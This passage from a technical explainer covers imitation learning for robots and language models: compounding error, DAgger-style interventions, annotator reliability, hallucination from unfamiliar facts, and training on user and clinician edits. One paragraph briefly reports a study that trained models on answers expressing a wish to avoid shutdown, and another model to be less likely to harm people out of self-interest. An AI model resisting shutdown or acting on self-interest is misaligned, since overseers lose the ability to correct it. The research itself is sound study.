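| Place a round nut (simulated) | 16 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 15.7 |
| Put a hammer in a drawer (simulated) | 4 | 24.7 | 20.8 | 31.8 |
| Slide a fried egg onto a plate (real robot) | 4 | 60 | 30 | 85 |

In the egg task, the first operator tilted the pan forwards, while some of the newcomers tilted it sideways. One policy trained on both methods moved the pan sideways and forwards and then failed, much like the robot that steers between left and right.

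Guiding people also worked better than removing their incompatible actions afterwards. Removing them left the two simulated results almost unchanged, at 9.7% and 22.0%. However, in the hammer and egg tasks, the same four people always gave demonstrations without guidance first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Guided operators also have to repeat the demonstrations that the software rejects.

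The method treats the first operator's way as the right one. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, if the first person pours the cereal before the milk, the software will push everyone else to do the same, whatever they prefer.

### Learning whom to trust

Another approach leaves the annotators alone and gives some of them less influence. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this for language models that choose from a fixed set of K labels. Each annotator i has a reliability rᵢ between 0 and 1, and the method treats the label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a blind guess:

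P(label | question, annotator i) = rᵢ · p(label | question) + (1 − rᵢ)/K

Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities together, without any known correct answers. Suppose there are four labels and the model gives an annotator's choice a probability of 0.2. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the formula gives that label a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.205. The model's share of this is 0.18/0.205, so the label changes the model 88% as much as usual. At a reliability of 0.1, the figure is only 8%, because most of the label's probability comes from guessing. An annotator's estimated reliability rises during training if their labels fit the patterns in the rest of the data.

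Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on four datasets with real annotators. They kept only the annotators who agreed most or least with the reference answers, so reliability varied more than it would in an ordinary workforce. The table shows the percentage of test answers that a 250-million-parameter model got right after training with one label per example.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | With learned reliability |
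|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.7 | 92.4 |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 63.7 | 67.8 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 62.1 | 62.5 |

Trained raters of similar quality had labelled the emotions, so the method had little to correct. When every example kept all its labels, the method also did slightly better on the first three tasks than an older technique that estimates each annotator's error rates before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the majority label often did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all the labels, because unreliable annotators could outvote the others.

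The formula assumes that wrong labels are blind guesses. In simulations, the method still helped when each unreliable annotator repeated one kind of error and that kind differed between annotators. Errors that most annotators share are more dangerous. If most of them think Australia's capital is Sydney, the method will tend to treat those who wrote "Canberra" as unreliable.

The method also requires a record of who supplied each label, and it can't work directly on free-written answers, because a careless writer has no short list of options to pick from at random. The underlying idea comes from work on imitating demonstrators of unequal skill.

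### When both ways are right

All of these methods can mistake an unusual style for a fault. Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning to Discern* that experts may do a task differently and equally well, so neither consistent actions nor resemblance to a chosen expert is a sufficient measure of skill. Removing demonstrations of one of two good ways to do a task can also make a robot less adaptable. If a box blocks the path on the left, a robot that has only seen people go left has no example to follow.

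Gandhi and colleagues reply that their method is for tasks where it doesn't matter which approach the robot takes. For example, a gripper can reach a nut by moving across and then down, or down and then across. For such tasks, the gain in reliability can easily justify the loss of variety, particularly with only a few dozen demonstrations.

Kuhar and colleagues instead ask people to grade a small share of the recordings. Their software learns from these grades to score short stretches of movement, then selects recordings from the rest. On the square-nut task, it found 43 of the 50 best recordings. It had already seen graded work by the same operators, so it may partly have recognised the operators rather than the quality of their work. Kuhar and colleagues report, however, that it also works with operators it has never seen. The method requires extra labour, and the graders still have to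 agree on what good work looks like.

A further proposal avoids grading by assuming that everyone means to teach the same thing. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, let training adjust each recorded action within a set radius to reach a simpler, more consistent policy. With a radius of 0.2, steering actions of −0.9 and −1.1 can both become −1, while left and right stay distinct. With a radius of 1, left and right can both become 0, and the robot again heads for the obstacle. The radius should therefore be larger than people's slips but smaller than the differences between their methods, but the recordings don't identify which variations are slips. Sagheb and Losey recommend a small radius for experts and a larger one for beginners.

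People who write text demonstrations sometimes disagree about what the answer should be. Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their method to tasks with a reference answer. For subjective questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, they point to researchers who predict each annotator's judgement separately or let the developer choose whose judgements count. Both options keep the minority's view available without giving it to users at random. The developer has to decide when the model should answer the painkiller question, because the 70/30 split only shows how many annotators took each side.

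## Situations and information the demonstrations leave out

Demonstrations by a skilled operator who always works the same way can leave a robot badly prepared. They show only the situations the operator got into, and a skilled operator rarely gets into trouble. The recordings also contain only what the cameras and sensors picked up, which may be less than the operator saw. The written answers used to train language models have the same two gaps.

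### How small errors grow

A policy that has learned to lift a mug from hundreds of clean recordings may still stop a centimetre too far to the left and nudge the mug with the gripper. No operator ever did that, so the policy has no example of what to do next, and its next action is more likely to be wrong than its first. Researchers call this problem compounding error. *π∗0.6* (2025), a post by Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π robot models, gives it as the reason robots trained by imitation often succeed at a task some of the time but seldom every time.

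How much damage it does depends on whether the policy can recover. Take a task of 100 steps and a policy that makes a mistake in 0.1% of them. If it repairs every mistake at once, an average of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps go wrong. If it never finds its way back, step t is wrong whenever a mistake has happened by then, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999^t. Over 100 steps this adds up to about 4.9. Some 90% of runs contain no mistake at all, and the rest go wrong for about half their length. Longer tasks widen the gap:

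| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if every mistake is repaired | Wrong steps if none is |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 |

In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved a general limit of this kind:

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a run, π is the learned policy, π_E is the expert who gave the demonstrations, and T is the number of steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. ε is the average probability, over the situations the expert visits, that the policy's action differs from the expert's. In the example, the extra cost is at most 100² × 0.001 = 10. This limit is about twice the 4.9 above because it covers the worst case, in which the whole risk falls on the first step, giving a 0.1 probability of an error that spoils all 100 steps.

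The proof does not assume that the policy can recover from its mistakes, so a policy that can may do far better than the limit. The error rate in the proof must be the policy's true rate on new runs by the expert, which may be higher than its rate on the training recordings.

### Few recordings show a recovery

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 1% of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, to see how often operators ran into problems and fixed them. Only 3.68% of the episodes contained a recovery, in which the operator brought the robot back from a bad position to a familiar earlier one. In 16.58%, the operator corrected a problem by continuing with the task.

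Robots trained on ordinary demonstrations rarely recover from failures. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) fine-tuned four policies for a cheap, imprecise robot arm, using 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks, and counted how often each policy recovered after a failure. The best, π₀.₅, recovered in 8 of 26 cases, and the worst in 1 of 31. A typical fault was to miss an object and then continue as if the gripper held it. Depending on the policy, moving a pen from left to right succeeded in 70% to 95% of attempts, but packing several snacks into a box succeeded in only 10% to 55%. Yu and Qiu did not test whether training on demonstrations of recovery would help, so some of these failures may be due to the hardware or the policies themselves.

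### Labelling the situations the learner reaches

A developer can fill this gap by letting the policy make mistakes and asking an expert what to do about them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell set out this method in 2011 as DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. As Hu and colleagues summarise it, the current policy runs, the expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reaches, and the developer adds these pairs to the data, trains again and repeats the cycle with the new policy. The frames after the mug is nudged would now have a label, such as backing off and lining up again.

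This also improves the mathematical limit on the extra cost, which becomes uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If steadying the mug takes five steps, u is 5 and the limit falls from 10 to 0.5. But if the mug can roll off the table and break, u may be close to 100, and the limit stays close to 10.

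People find it hard to supply such labels for a robot they aren't controlling, especially when it needs a new joint command 50 times a second. Most teams therefore use human-gated DAgger, a version that collects interventions like those in the toilet-cleaning dataset.

### How much interventions help

Hu and colleagues tested interventions on several tasks, including hanging a shirt with two robot arms, where interventions improved the policy more than the same amount of additional full demonstrations. Their protocol, RaC, did better still. In RaC, the operator first returns the robot to a position familiar from the demonstrations, then completes the current step and ends the attempt. In an ordinary intervention, the operator usually continues from wherever the robot got stuck.

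Returning to an earlier step is easier for a robot to learn than completing the next one because many end positions are acceptable. A robot hanging a shirt can put it back almost anywhere on the table, but must insert the hanger precisely into the collar. Returning also lets the robot try again. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, three attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent and failures do no lasting damage.

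The RaC policy hung the shirt in 78.3% of attempts after 5 hours of data. An earlier project had reached 75.0% with 5,345 demonstrations, or about 89 hours. The two projects used different equipment and policies, so the whole difference can't be attributed to interventions. In Hu and colleagues' controlled comparison, full demonstrations required at least twice as much data as RaC for the same result. That comparison may slightly overstate RaC's advantage, because its measure of human effort excluded successful runs without an intervention, even though someone had to be ready to step in.

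*Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports an even larger gain, from a weaker starting point. People first folded a cardboard box and hung up a jacket while sensors tracked their heads and the grippers they held, and software converted the movements into robot motions. A policy trained only on these recordings got an average of 6.8% of the way through the two tasks. The average rose to 50.7% after one round of 60 corrected robot runs per task, and to 79.8% after a second round. Each round took the robot further into the task, where new failures appeared for the operator to correct.

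Some of that gain probably came simply from adding robot data, because the first policy had been trained without any. A policy trained only on the corrected robot runs reached 73.4%. The project did not compare the corrections with 60 ordinary teleoperated demonstrations, which would have been difficult to collect without a policy that already performed most of the task.

The project also tested whether to keep the parts of each run that the policy carried out by itself. Keeping them gave the 79.8%, while training on the operator's parts alone gave 69.8%. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, drop the policy's actions from any run with an intervention. The approaches may differ because every *Pixel-UMI* run ended in success, so the policy's own actions were mostly worth copying.

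### When to step in

Operators who correct a robot only after it makes a mistake can teach it to recover when nothing has gone wrong. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compared human corrections made after a mistake with those made just before one. Policies trained on the late corrections performed 214 unnecessary recoveries in 120 successful runs, compared with 21 for policies trained on the early ones. This is probably because camera images from just before and after a missed grasp are so similar that a policy trained on many retreats near an object may retreat from one it was about to grasp correctly.

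This doesn't contradict the results from RaC, whose operators also step in when a failure seems imminent. But it means the number of recoveries a robot performs is a poor measure of its skill, because some recoveries keep the task from failing while others only make it longer.

The operator may also step in at the wrong point. Physical Intelligence describes a robot that picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle and later fails to insert it. A person who takes over at the insertion shows how to rescue a bad grasp but leaves the original recording of the grasp uncorrected.

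For this reason the company combines corrections with reinforcement learning. In the accompanying paper, *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues train a second network to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. The software labels the robot's actions as good if they shorten the predicted time by enough, and as bad otherwise. The policy trains on both kinds of action with their labels, and when the robot is at work, the policy is instructed to produce good ones. The operator's corrections always count as good, although Amin and colleagues concede that people can't guarantee the best action and that taking over can disrupt the robot.

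With this method, the robot made more than twice as many espresso drinks per hour, folded more than twice as many mixed laundry items per hour, and failed about half as often. Corrections accounted for only part of the improvement. For assembling boxes, each round of training used 600 runs without help and 360 with interventions. For folding T-shirts, two rounds without any corrections raised output by 50%. The policy for T-shirts and shorts did worse when the team kept the demonstrations and corrections but removed the robot's independent runs. Amin and colleagues found that the relative value of corrections and independent runs depends on the task, and that using both generally works best.

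### The same effect in text

A language model can also end up in situations its training examples don't cover. During training with teacher forcing, it always continues the demonstrator's words, but in use it continues its own, including any mistakes. Physical Intelligence argues that this matters less for language models because a written answer doesn't change the world the model must respond to next. The company gives no data for this claim, but reasoning models offer some indirect support.

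*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model wrote an average of 10,178 tokens per mathematics problem and got 59% of the answers right. If one token in a thousand had been a mistake the model could not correct, fewer than one in 20,000 answers of that length would have been right. Either mistakes that ruin an answer are much rarer than that, or the model corrects many of them. Both are probably true, since a clumsy word seldom ruins a calculation and these models learn to check their work.

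Human demonstrations may teach little of this checking. People usually write up the solution that worked and leave out their false starts. Lin and colleagues at Baichuan found that such omissions can make a model worse at number sequences. Like a clean robot recording, a polished solution doesn't show what to do after a mistake.

Training on the model's own answers avoids the mismatch. Zhao and colleagues had the model write several answers to each problem, kept those that were correct and short, and fine-tuned the model on them. The average answer fell from 10,178 to 2,186 tokens, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%. They attribute the result mainly to training on the model's own text. As in DAgger, the training data come from situations the learner reaches, but no expert adds a better continuation, so the method depends on the model already being able to produce some good answers.

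A language model is more like a robot when it runs programs or browses websites. If it deletes the wrong file or submits a form incorrectly, that changes what it sees next, and it may not be able to undo the error. Physical Intelligence's explanation implies that compounding errors should matter more in these tasks than in a single written answer.

### A block outside the camera's view

Corrections don't help much if the policy's input leaves out what the operator saw. For *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer team put a block outside a robot's initial field of view. The robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand and put it down elsewhere. The team collected demonstrations in three ways and tested each resulting policy 30 times.

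| How the operator worked | Correct arm (%) | Block moved successfully (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly and reached for it | 50 | 33 |
| Saw only the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53 | 40 |
| Leaned the robot over to find the block, then reached | 100 | 60 |

In the first two cases, the operator always chose the correct arm, but the images at that moment were the same whether the block lay to the left or the right, so a policy can do no better than give each arm a probability of one half. The resulting loss is the same as if two operators had disagreed, and more recordings won't lower it. Restricting the operator to the robot's cameras made no clear difference either, because the operator still acted on prior knowledge. The policy could choose correctly only when the demonstrations included the search.

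The search improved the choice of arm but apparently not the handling of the block. If a successful move requires the correct arm, the first two policies succeeded in about 67% and 75% of the trials in which they chose correctly, compared with 60% for the third. With so few trials, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Leaning over to look takes time and doesn't move the block, so an automatic filter that removes slow stretches could discard the most informative part of the recording. The Maniformer team recommends keeping such movements. If the block disappears from view again before the robot reaches for it, the policy also needs some record of earlier images.

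Demonstrations can also leave out information a robot needs when a camera is missing. In one *Pixel-UMI* task, a robot had to fetch a computer mouse without hitting a chair in front of the desk. Policies with a head camera and two wrist cameras completed 82.5% of the task on average, but those with only the wrist cameras completed 20%, because the robot's arms were often in front of the chair, where the wrist cameras couldn't see it. The wrist-only policies also learned from the demonstrators' hand movements but not their head movements, so the missing camera may not explain the whole difference.

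### Facts the model does not know

The bank's support operators had a similar advantage over their model because they could read customer records that it couldn't. The same gap appears when a doctor corrects a drafted medical note from memory, or when someone answers a factual question using something they know or have looked up but the model never learned.

Demonstrations can teach a model to invent facts when they rely on information the model lacks. Suppose someone asks when a small village opened its library, and the demonstrator correctly writes "1937". Before training, the model outputs "I'm not sure" 60% of the time and otherwise names one of 100 candidate years with equal probability. It therefore gives "1937" a probability of 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, for a loss of 5.5. If it learns nothing about the library but always names a year, the probability rises to 0.01 and the loss falls to 4.6.

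Once a model has learned to answer a question about a village with a year, it can reduce the loss further only by memorising the correct year. Each fact may appear only once in the data, whereas every example of this kind rewards the model for naming a year. The demonstrator followed the rule "give the year if you know it", but the data contain only the question and the answer. When asked about another village, the model may therefore name a year just as confidently without knowing the answer.

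In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on short factual questions and varied how many of the answers it already knew. The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it began to get more questions wrong that it could have answered before. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of the unfamiliar facts by then. The experiment used one model and brief answers, so the effect may differ in size for newer models and long explanations.

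A developer can reduce the risk by including the writer's source in the prompt, so that the model learns to take the year from a document. This is like letting the robot look for the block. If there is no source, the developer can ask the model the question several times before training it on the demonstrations, and use "I don't know" as the target if it never gets the answer right. The demonstrators can't do this alone because they can't tell what the model knows.

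### Reasons left unstated

Demonstrators also know why they answer as they do, and a model that never sees the reason may learn too narrow a rule. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, show this with a trivial habit, drawing a box around the final answer. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with boxed answers, then asked it other questions, such as what gift to buy. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers. When every training answer began with a sentence saying that the writer always boxes the final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

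Once the model has written the rule, it tends to follow it. That can't be the full explanation, because an irrelevant sentence saying the question belonged to a larger set raised the rate to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy don't know why. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%, and the stated reason did clearly better than all of them.

### Wording unlike the model's own

Training on a correct, complete and well-explained answer can still do some harm if its wording is far from what the model would have written. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this by keeping the content of the training answers nearly constant and varying which model phrased them. GPT-4.1 wrote answers that expressed either concern for animals or a wish to avoid being shut down. Then either GPT-4.1 or the student model, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote the answers to make the reasons more explicit, and the student trained on one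 of the two versions.

The student kept more of its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, after training on its own rewrites than on GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Sonnet 5, another company's model, also lowered the score, but rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved it about as well as the student's own. The score therefore seems to depend on how close the text is to the student's usual way of writing, not on how capable the writer is. GPT-4.1's rewrites instilled both attitudes more strongly, so a developer may have to accept a lower GPQA score to get stronger attitudes.

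A possible reason is that the imitation loss pushes harder toward words to which the student gives a low probability. If the student gives "so" a probability of 0.70 and "hence" 0.02, training pushes "hence" upward with a strength of 0.98 when "hence" is the target, but pushes "so" upward with a strength of only 0.30 when "so" is the target. Over thousands of answers, such differences could change the model considerably without teaching it anything about the subject.

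Nobody wrote the unfamiliar text in this experiment by hand, so whether human wording does the same damage is still unknown. The same reasoning suggests that it could, particularly in models that have already gone through several stages of training and developed their own style. A model fresh from pretraining has learned mostly from text people wrote, so a contractor's phrasing should be more familiar to it. The damage may also depend on the amount of training and on how much reasoning the answers contain, since the experiment changed the wording of explanations, not just brief replies.

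If the problem does carry over to human demonstrations, the developer should be able to remedy it by having the student model rewrite each human answer in its own words. Someone would need to check that no important fact goes missing, as may have happened with the bank operators' replies.

The other remedy is to leave the demonstrations as they are and mix in ordinary questions that the student has answered itself. De la Fuente and Conmy did this with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which they trained on Claude's answers to make it less likely to harm people out of self-interest. The mixture restored most of the lost GPQA score and kept the new behaviour. Sonnet's answers to the same ordinary questions did not restore the score, so the benefit came from the student's own text. When the student's answers came only after the main training, the score recovered but the new behaviour weakened.

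## What partial rewrites can and cannot teach

People who correct a model's draft usually leave most of it unchanged. If an editor changes 2 words of a 120-word answer, the other 118 are still the model's own, so training on the result should cause little of the harm that unfamiliar wording can. The edit also shows where the model went wrong, just as a person's intervention shows where a robot did. But if a contractor writes a new answer to the same prompt, it may avoid the draft's mistake without anyone noticing that the model tends to make it.

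Developers can sometimes get edits for free, because people who use a writing assistant correct its drafts for their own purposes. Paid annotators can also edit as part of their other work. Lin and colleagues at Baichuan have annotators rank several model answers and modify one if even the best falls short. The modified answer serves as a target for SFT and as the preferred answer in a comparison. Some of the rankings Meta used for Llama 3 (2024) put an edited answer first, the answer the annotator had chosen second, and the rejected answer last.

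### Three ways to train on an edit

Let x be the prompt, y the model's draft and y′ the edited text. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse three ways to train a policy π on n such records. Imitation ignores the draft and treats the edited text as an ordinary demonstration:

L = −(1/n) Σ log π(y′ᵢ|xᵢ)

Alternatively, the engineer can assume that the user preferred the edited text to the draft and train on that comparison. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward model:

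L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(β log[π(y′ᵢ|xᵢ)/π_ref(y′ᵢ|xᵢ)] − β log[π(yᵢ|xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ)])

Here π_ref is the model that wrote the drafts, β is a positive constant, and σ is the same function as in InstructGPT's reward-model loss. The loss falls when training makes the edited text more probable relative to the draft.

The remaining option uses only the amount of editing. Software counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn y into y′, which gives a cost c. A network f learns to predict this cost from the prompt and the draft, by minimising (f(x, y) − c)². Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to lower

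f(x, y) + β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The second term penalises moving away from the original model, as in InstructGPT. The editor's wording affects training only through the count.

### Two corrected words in 120

Suppose the 120-word answer tells a patient that an appointment is "next Tuesday", and the editor corrects it to "this Friday". For simplicity, each word is one token. The model gave each unchanged word a probability of 0.9 and each corrected word 0.05. The table totals the upward push (1 − p) and the loss (−ln p) under imitation.

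| | 118 unchanged words | 2 corrected words | Share from the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 118 | 2 | 1.7% |
| Total upward push | 11.8 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Total loss | 12.4 | 6.0 | 33% |

The two corrected words have more influence than their 1.7% share of the words suggests, because the model had given them a low probability. But the model can still remove two-thirds of the loss by raising the probability of words it would have written anyway.

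Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suspect in *HelpSteer3* that this caused a fault in an editing model they trained at NVIDIA. The model learned to reproduce a person's edited version from a prompt, a draft and written feedback. In a substantial fraction of cases it returned the draft unchanged, which the human editors had not done. The team therefore built comparisons in which a good edit is ranked above either an unchanged copy or an edit that ignored the feedback.

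A masked loss removes the unchanged words from the calculation:

L = −Σ mₜ log π(y′ₜ | x, y′₁ … y′ₜ₋₁)

The mask mₜ is 1 for a changed word and 0 for any other, so "this Friday" supplies the whole loss of 6.0. The policy may then forget how to write the rest of the answer, since no part of the loss directly prevents it. A compromise is to set mₜ to 0.1 for unchanged words, which leaves the correction with 83% of the loss. Masking also can't handle deletions, because an editor who strikes out a false sentence and adds nothing leaves no new word to train on.

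A deletion does affect the DPO loss, because the draft still contains the false sentence. DPO also concentrates training on the change. If "next Tuesday" is words 60 and 61, the first 59 words have the same probability in both versions, so they cancel exactly in the loss. The words after the correction cancel only approximately, because they follow slightly different text. Suppose training doubles the probability of each corrected word, halves that of each word it replaced, and changes nothing else. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.564. But the loss depends only on the difference between the versions, so it can fall even if both versions, including the words they share, become less probable.

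The edit rate is a poor measure of the draft's quality in this example. Two replacements in 120 words give a rate of 0.017 per word, which makes the draft look almost perfect, even though a patient relying on it would miss the appointment. Swapping two harmless synonyms would give the same rate.

### Marking errors without correcting them

An editor can also mark a wrong word without replacing it. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) compared marking with correcting. They recruited ten native German speakers, mostly translation students, to work on machine translations of English TED talks. Each participant corrected 100 sentences, marked the errors in another 100, and chose between the two methods for 100 more.

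Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. To train on the marks, the team gave each word of the draft a weight δ:

L = −Σ δₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The best version set δ to 0.5 for unmarked words and −0.5 for marked ones, so training lowered the probability of the marked words. In the example above, marks would make the model less likely to write "next Tuesday" but would not teach it to write "this Friday" instead.

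The team fine-tuned a translation model on about 1,000 sentences of each kind and compared its output with independent human translations. The table shows the difference between the two in edits per 100 words, so lower numbers are better.

| Training data | Edits per 100 words |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.6 |
| All corrections | 57.4 |
| A fifth of the corrections, about as much labour as the marks | 57.9 |
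| Marks | 57.4 |
| Random marks | 58.1 |

For roughly equal labour, training on marks worked slightly better than training on corrections. The gains are small, and the model is far weaker than current ones. Three bilingual raters compared the fine-tuned models with the original on 120 translations each. They judged 49% of the translations better after training on corrections and 43% after training on marks.

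The exact location of the errors seems to have mattered little. When the team gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based only on the share of words the participant had corrected, the result was also 57.4. Real marks beat random ones, so they carried some information, but perhaps mainly about which sentences were bad.

Participants couldn't mark a missing word or a wrong word order. They also agreed less about how much of a sentence to mark than about how much to correct. Agreement was 0.20 for marking and 0.54 for correcting, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

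Marking where an error is may be more useful to a model that has to correct the error itself. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) describes a pilot study in which a language model was told to correct mistranslated terms in its own output. Without marks, it rated its translations as correct and did not follow the instruction. When the prompt included human marks, it made twice as many changes to the marked words, and human evaluators judged nearly 70% of the changes correct.

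### When each method does best

Misra and colleagues asked how close each training method can get to an ideal policy, π\*, which needs as little editing as possible without moving too far from the original model. Their proofs for imitation and DPO rest on an assumption about users:

q(y′|x, y) / q(y|x, y′) = π\*(y′|x) / π\*(y|x)

Here q(y′|x, y) is the probability that a user turns draft y into y′. If the ideal policy gives one email three times the probability of another, users turn the worse email into the better one three times as often as the reverse. Misra and colleagues also assume that a single edit has some minimum chance, γ, of producing the best possible answer, and that the model can represent the ideal policy.

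On these assumptions, one round of editing shrinks the distance between the model's answers and the ideal ones to at most 1 − γ times what it was. If the distance is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, the edited answers may still be 0.4 away. This bound is zero only if users always correct the drafts fully or the drafts were already ideal. Otherwise, a model trained to imitate the edited answers can keep part of the gap however much data the developer collects, because more edits of the same kind only teach it to copy incomplete corrections more exactly.

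DPO has no such floor, because it learns from the direction of the change. With enough data, it can come as close to the ideal as the developer wants. It needs more data if the drafts and edits cover few of the answers the trained policy might give.

Training on edit cost can also come arbitrarily close, and the proof doesn't require the assumption about how users edit. The method works best when the edit cost is easy to predict and the original model already gives good answers reasonably often. The proof covers a cautious version, which assumes the highest plausible cost for each answer. This version is impractical to compute in general, so Misra and colleagues left training on edit cost out of their experiments.

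They tested the other two methods on summaries and emails. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user and edited them according to hidden preferences, such as bullet points and brevity, which depended on the type of source article. A thorough user applied every preference, while a partial user applied only a random selection each time. The team collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user. At test time the user was always thorough. The table shows the average amount of editing per word of draft over 200 requests, so lower is better.

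| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among the trained policies during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation learning almost halved the amount of editing that summaries needed when the training edits were thorough, but barely reduced it when they were partial. This fits the theory well. The difference was much smaller for emails.

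The results for DPO are harder to interpret. It beat imitation on emails with both kinds of user, but when it learned from thorough edits, its summaries were worse than those the model wrote without training. DPO policies also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the team had to remove the repetition before scoring. With partial edits, DPO's lead over imitation on summaries was smaller than the variation between imitation's training runs. When another model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user at test time, the two methods scored about the same, with 0.78 for DPO and 0.77 for imitation.

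Adding the imitation and DPO losses together worked very well on summaries, probably because imitation kept the good answer likely while DPO emphasised the change. But on emails with partial edits, the combination did hardly better than no training. The last row of the table shows a system that tried the trained policies on live requests and increasingly favoured the one whose drafts users edited least. It was never the best option, but its worst shortfall was slightly smaller than that of any other method. A developer who doesn't know how thoroughly users edit might reasonably choose it.

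### When clinicians add what the model could not know

The simulated users edited to satisfy a list of preferences, but real users also know things the model doesn't. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied this in medicine, where software drafts a note from the audio of an appointment and the clinician corrects it. Most of the team had ties to Abridge, a company that makes such software.

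They analysed 30,000 anonymised encounters from more than 50 specialties in the United States, recorded between 2023 and 2026, and compared the draft and final versions of the section with the clinician's assessment and treatment plan. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one edit that the drafting model's inputs did not support. A researcher checked a random sample of 20 encounters and confirmed 80%, so they estimate the true share at 0.57 × 0.80, or just over 45%. With such a small sample, the true share could easily be a third or a half. The estimate also omits any notes in which the flagging model missed an unsupported edit.

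Many of these additions are probably true, since the clinician may have examined the patient, read a new laboratory result or talked to a colleague. But a model trained to produce them from inputs that lack this information learns to make up plausible details, much as fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can teach it to guess.

Jeong and colleagues classify each edit in three ways:

- A clinical edit changes the medical content. It may correct a fact, add an omission, remove an inessential detail, make a term more specific (such as "vancomycin" for "antibiotics"), or change how certain a statement sounds. A non-clinical edit changes only style or layout.
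- A clinical edit is grounded if the model's inputs support it and ungrounded if they don't.
- A global edit is one that most clinicians would make. A personal edit reflects one clinician's habits, such as a liking for bullet points.

The real notes are confidential, so the training experiments used semi-synthetic data. Three small language models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database, using the earlier notes from each stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's actual summary, which supplied the added facts. Nurse practitioners reviewed a sample of 25 edits and judged them all reasonable.

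These edits were often much larger than "partial" suggests. The Qwen-2.5-7B drafts used for training averaged 107 words before editing and 305 afterwards. Busy clinicians may well make smaller edits.

GPT-5.5 also classified the edits, and its judgements about whether an edit was grounded matched those of clinicians 75% to 80% of the time. The team fine-tuned each model by imitation, either on the raw edited summaries or on versions in which software had undone the ungrounded edits. The table gives results for two of the models. Overlap measures how well the model's medical terms match those in the clinician's summary, from which the team had removed unsupported claims. Support is the share of the model's claims that the earlier notes back up. Accuracy is an overall score from 1 to 5.

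| Model and training data | Overlap (%) | Support (%) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, no fine-tuning | 23.0 | 86.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, raw edits | 35.9 | 79.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, ungrounded edits undone | 35.5 | 87.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no fine-tuning | 25.3 | 90.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, raw edits | 38.0 | 75.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ungrounded edits undone | 37.1 | 88.0 | 3.3 |

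Training on the raw edits made all three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, include more of what clinicians consider important, but also state more that the notes didn't support. Undoing the ungrounded edits kept nearly all of the gain in important content and removed most or all of the increase in unsupported statements.

In a further test with Qwen, the team undid 0%, 30%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the ungrounded edits. As they undid more, support rose steadily from 75.3% to 88.0%, while overlap stayed between 37% and 38%. The ungrounded edits therefore caused most of the drop in support and almost none of the gain in overlap.

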